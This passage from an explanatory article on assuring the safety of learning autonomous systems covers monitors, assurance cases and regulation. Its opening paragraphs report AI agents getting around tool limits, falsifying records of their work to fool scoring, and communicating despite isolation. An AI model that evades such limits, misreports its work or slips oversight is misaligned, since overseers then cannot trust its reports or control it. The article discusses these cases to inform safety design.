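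Software limits can also fail. The limits on Claude's web-fetching tool were built into the tool, not just requested, but Claude still found a way around them. A rule on one tool restricts an agent only if the agent can't get the same result another way.

A runtime monitor also needs records that the agent can't alter. In about 7 per cent of the records it examined, METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified some of what they appeared to have done. These cases occurred in small tests, and the deception targeted the scoring program rather than people. A monitor that relied on those records would have received the same false information.

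A shield that looks ahead is even harder to build because it needs a model of what can follow each action. That model can be small for an underwater vehicle, but a single command from a coding agent can start a program that does almost anything, so a small model of its consequences is much harder to write. Without such a model, designers can check each command separately, but an agent may still cause harm through a series of commands that each pass the check.

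Designers can avoid some of these predictions by limiting what the agent can reach. After the cases it reported, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. An agent with no connection can't submit a false tip, whatever goals it forms or lessons it has stored, but it also can't do work that needs the live web. The separation also has to be real. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they were able to communicate through an internal service they shared.

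## Arguing that a system which keeps learning is safe enough to use

Before launching the underwater vehicle, its operator has to decide whether all the proofs, trials, monitors and fallbacks add up to enough. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision. It has four parts:

- a claim, such as "the vehicle can always return to its safe point within 20 minutes"
- evidence, such as a proof or a set of trial results
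- an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim
- the assumptions that the argument needs, such as a limit on the current.

Engineers often call an assurance case about safety a safety case. They usually start with one broad claim and divide it into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. If a piece of evidence later stops applying, they can trace which claims depended on it.

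### A short case for the underwater vehicle

In an invented example, the top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe to survey one region on its own for 28 days. The claim applies only within these operating limits:

- the current never exceeds 1 metre per second
- the whole region lies within 1,000 metres of the safe point
- no more than one vessel is within sonar range at a time.

Four smaller claims support the top one.

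| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal choice: the agent adopts the goal of retreating as soon as it believes a hostile vessel is near | Model checking of the goal rules | The rules on board are the ones the designers checked |
| Learned models: if a vessel pings with its engine running, the agent believes within ten seconds that a hostile vessel is near | Model checking of the models on board, and measurements of how often the sonar mislabels sounds | The agent still uses the models that the designers checked |
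| Monitoring: a separate monitor detects a missed deadline or an excessive current within a minute | Tests with deliberate faults | The agent can't alter the monitor, and the instruments work |
| Fallback: a simple controller can reach the safe point within 20 minutes from anywhere in the region | A proof of the return time, and trial returns | The current stays within its limit, nothing blocks the way, and the safe point is safe |

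The monitor provides a second chance to retreat if the agent's beliefs or goals are wrong. Suppose the agent misses one hostile vessel in 20, and so does the monitor. If the failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in 400. But if both use the same sonar labels, and the sonar mislabels the pings in one encounter in 50, both fail at least that often. Anyone arguing that the system is safe therefore has to show that the agent and the monitor don't share a cause of failure.

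### Which claim fails first

For the vehicle that learned to expect pings after dark, the claim about learned models would be the first to lose support, because the evidence for it applies to the models the vehicle had at launch. Its goal rules have not changed, and the return-time proof depends only on its speed and the current.

A claim that loses its evidence isn't necessarily false, because the new model might be better than the old one. In this case it is false, since the vehicle would mistake a hostile vessel at night for a harmless one. The designers could have the vehicle handle every update in this order:

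1. It stores the new model as a candidate and continues to act on the old one.
2. A checker tests whether pings and engine noise together still lead the agent to believe that a hostile vessel is near.
3. If the candidate fails, the vehicle rejects it and records the unexplained pings for engineers on shore.
4. Until the engineers respond, the vehicle retreats from every ping that it can't explain.
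5. If it has to retreat too often to do useful work, it ends the mission.

In the example, the research ship's pings would have interrupted three of the five surveys. Those are many interruptions for a harmless ship, but the vehicle would also have retreated from the hostile vessel on the sixth survey.

If the candidate version passes the check, the safety case needs new evidence that names that version. The check restores only the part of the claim it tests, so the designers must also ask whether the update affects anything else, such as the vehicle's energy estimates.

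Without these steps, the vehicle would change as it learned, and the unchanged written case would no longer describe it. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) warns that online learning can invalidate a previously accepted assurance case.

### What the University of York's guidance covers

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides template arguments and an eight-stage process for filling them in. The stages cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification.

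The first stage defines what the system does on its own and where it can do so safely. This definition needs enough detail. For example, an office robot's designers might list "walls" and forget that some sensors can't detect glass ones. For the underwater vehicle, "vessels" would be too broad if some use sonar and others drag nets. Hawkins and colleagues accept that designers can't list every scenario in a complex, open environment. They ask for evidence that the list is as complete as possible, and for a system that can adapt safely to scenarios that aren't on it.

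The seventh stage deals with a system that leaves its operating limits. Designers have to show that the system recognises when it is approaching or crossing a limit from either side. They check whether it could detect this too early, too late or by mistake, and whether it could switch rapidly back and forth. A margin helps, as in the example of a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour, with gusts of up to 20, but treats 12 as its limit. The underwater vehicle could similarly turn back when it measures a current of 0.8 metres per second.

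The system then needs a strategy that minimises risk outside the boundary. A submersible that sinks below its permitted depth might rise again. Handing control to a person is impossible when an underwater vehicle is out of contact. It is also difficult in a car, where Hawkins and colleagues note that a driver can take about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over.

The top claim in the SACE template covers the system's whole operational life, but the guidance describes only work done before deployment and leaves safety management during operation to other processes. This is a serious gap for an agent that learns, because the agent can become unsafe without leaving its operating limits. The vehicle that misunderstood the pings, for example, was in the right region, in a permitted current, with one vessel nearby. The seventh stage would not have helped, because the change was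 in the agent rather than the environment.

SACE refers designers to a companion method for individual components that use machine learning, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the method builds safety assurance into a component's development in six stages, from defining the component's role and requirements, through its data, training and verification, to its deployment in the wider system.

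AMLAS would suit the program that labels sounds as pings or engine noise if that program stayed the same after launch. If it kept training at sea, each update would produce a new model from new data, and the designers would have to repeat at least AMLAS's data, training and verification stages. Someone would have to automate that work or bring the vehicle back to shore.

### Assurance cases that use data from operation

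Some researchers leave parts of the assurance case open and have the system complete them as it runs. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes ENTRUST, a method for software that monitors itself, analyses what has changed, plans a response and carries it out. Designers write the argument's structure beforehand, but the evidence for a particular configuration becomes available only while the software is running.

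The worked example is an underwater vehicle whose controller selects a configuration with two of three sensors on and a speed of 3.2 metres per second. The controller then generates verification evidence that this configuration meets three of the vehicle's requirements, and adds it to the case. The resulting argument covers only the configuration in use. This works well when the system chooses among settings that designers have already described, but a newly learned event, such as pings after dark, may need a claim that nobody included in the structure.

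*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews other approaches. Some use monitors to detect when an assumption from the design stage no longer holds. Others change the argument after detecting a hazard, or strengthen and weaken claims as new evidence arrives. It finds that methods used during operation generally have no strong connection to the verification done during design, and it proposes a framework to join the two.

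Software that evaluates an assurance case also needs limits. In *ACCESS* (2024), engineers choose which parts of the case to update during operation, and a program repeatedly checks whether those parts are still valid. The program reports the result but must not control the system, which can use the report to return to a safe state. This separation prevents an error in the program from directly changing what the system does, but the system still needs a reliable component to respond to the report.

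*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* aims to replace subjective ratings of an argument with measurements of the system. It estimates the uncertainty in properties that matter for dependability and demonstrates the approach on an aviation system. It leaves the use of these estimates in dynamic updates to future work.

Good measurements can still support the wrong conclusion. Suppose the underwater vehicle's safety case treats more accurate predictions as support for its claim about learned models. After the agent learns to expect pings after dark, it predicts the research ship's pings correctly, which strengthens the claim even though the vehicle has become less safe. Designers can avoid this by measuring whether the agent recognises hostile vessels, which is what the claim is about. At sea, however, the vehicle may meet very few hostile vessels and may never learn whether it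 judged them correctly.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends connecting each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence is valid. It says that methods for revising assurance cases over a system's life still need research, so designers can't yet adopt a standard method.

### Four ways to manage updates

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by restricting when and how the agent learns. They have four main options:

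- freeze the models at launch
- collect data at sea, train on shore and release each new version after checking it
- let the agent learn at sea within bounds that they approved beforehand
- let it learn at sea without restrictions.

The third option needs one proof for the whole permitted range. Let 𝓜_ok be the set of models the designers allow, and let Safe(M) mean that the vehicle meets its safety requirements when it uses model M. Before launch, the designers prove:

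Safe(M) for every M in 𝓜_ok

A safety proof covers every update if it holds for every model the agent can select. For example, the agent might learn any value for the current between 0 and 1 metre per second, while the fallback controller always assumes 1. A better estimate then saves energy without affecting the proof of the return time.

The bounds must be measured from the values at launch, not from those of the previous version, because small permitted changes can add up, as they did with the worn bearing.

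A hypothetical mission shows how much each option limits the vehicle's ability to adapt. On day 3 of a 28-day mission, the vehicle finds that the current has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. It also runs into a fishing net and frees itself. The vehicle is out of contact, so engineers on shore receive its data only when it returns 25 days later. They then test the new version in 299 simulated missions, the number needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. At 20 missions a day, this takes another 15 days, so the new version is ready 40 days after the vehicle ran into the net.

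| Option | Uses the new current estimate | Learns to recognise nets | Could adopt the false rule about pings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen models | Never | Never | No |
| Checked releases | 40 days later | 40 days later | Only if the tests miss it |
| Approved bounds | The same day | Not during the mission | Not if the bounds exclude new events |
| Unrestricted learning | The same day | Possibly the same day | Yes |

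Freezing the models makes the safety case easiest to maintain, but the case can still become invalid if conditions at sea change. Checked releases let people question a new rule before any vehicle uses it, and the whole fleet can then benefit from one vehicle's experience. The delay this check causes matters most when a hazard appears suddenly. Approved bounds work best for quantities such as currents and energy use, whose permitted range designers can describe in advance.

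For this vehicle, the second and third options work well together. It could adjust its estimates at sea and wait for engineers to approve new kinds of events. It would still need a safe response to its first net, because it wouldn't learn about nets in time under either option.

If learning is unrestricted, the safety case can rely only on components that learning can't affect. The designers could still argue that the vehicle can return to its safe point. They could argue that it will recognise a hostile vessel only if a fixed monitor detects the pings and engine noise itself and starts the retreat. They would have no basis for claiming that the agent chooses goals the operator would accept.

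### What regulators allow after release

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for systems that continue to learn. Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and any later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 43 exempts changes caused by continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs.

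These rules resemble an approach that allows learning within approved bounds. A change can count as a substantial modification if it is unplanned and affects compliance with the Act, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. The rules would therefore accommodate an agent that adjusted a number within a documented range more easily than one that learned a new kind of event.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 29 June that the Council of the EU had given final approval to changes that simplify some of the AI rules.

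The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. It finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. The plan can include updates that software applies automatically, but the device must keep its intended use.

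Such a plan for the underwater vehicle might permit new estimates of current and energy use, require every update to pass the test with pings and engine noise, and exclude new explanations for pings. However, neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance would apply to the vehicle's naval mission, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes and the guidance covers only medical devices.

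European aviation rules are more cautious about learning in operation. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) summarises their basic requirement as safe operation under all foreseeable conditions. It predicted no change to the regulation if systems learned only offline, but it found that existing standards didn't explain well enough how to show that a machine-learning component complies.

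In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance in Issue 02 of its concept paper. The guidance applies to models that are frozen at approval and excludes online learning. Even for frozen models, EASA initially accepts supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only for aviation software below the two most critical levels. The paper is limited to systems that assist people or work under their full oversight, so it doesn't cover an agent that chooses its own goals while out of contact.

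EASA published proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a person may be absent during the operation. Including reinforcement learning doesn't by itself permit learning in flight, because engineers can train an agent by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval.

EASA (2026) also told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific about its approach. It asks for configuration control, which tracks the exact version in use, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance, changing data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. These guidance documents and proposals don't yet give a clear route to approval for an aircraft that learns freely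 in flight.

### When the case becomes paperwork

Critics object that an assurance case can be written to justify a decision already made. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The work on it had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

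The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that the format encourages this kind of mistake, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends looking for ways the system could be unsafe. This bias could be especially strong with a learning agent, because everyone involved has a reason to want an update approved if it improves performance.

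Supporters of safety cases reply that Nimrod's was a bad one, and that the same information would have been even harder to question if it had been scattered across separate reports. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate them on the main dangers. He called these shorter versions risk cases.

A written case also shows who accepted a risk on whose behalf. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers decide whether an autonomous car's risks are acceptable, while its occupants and other road users bear them. They ask developers to document and communicate the basis for that decision. Fishing crews also bear a risk they didn't accept, since they could collide with the underwater vehicle but have no part in approving its launch. Documentation would help them challenge that approval only if they could read it and someone had to answer them.

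Independent reviewers can reduce the bias if they have the authority to reject the case and the time to look for counterexamples. Designers can also write down before launch which results would make them withdraw a claim. For the underwater vehicle, these could include a single failure in testing to recognise a hostile vessel, or a model on board that doesn't match any approved version. The vehicle could then return automatically instead of waiting for people to agree that something is wrong.

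These conditions are a stronger reply than a promise to review the case regularly, but people can still choose weak ones or relax them when they become inconvenient. An independent reviewer should therefore have to agree before the operator changes a condition, particularly after the vehicle has failed to meet it.
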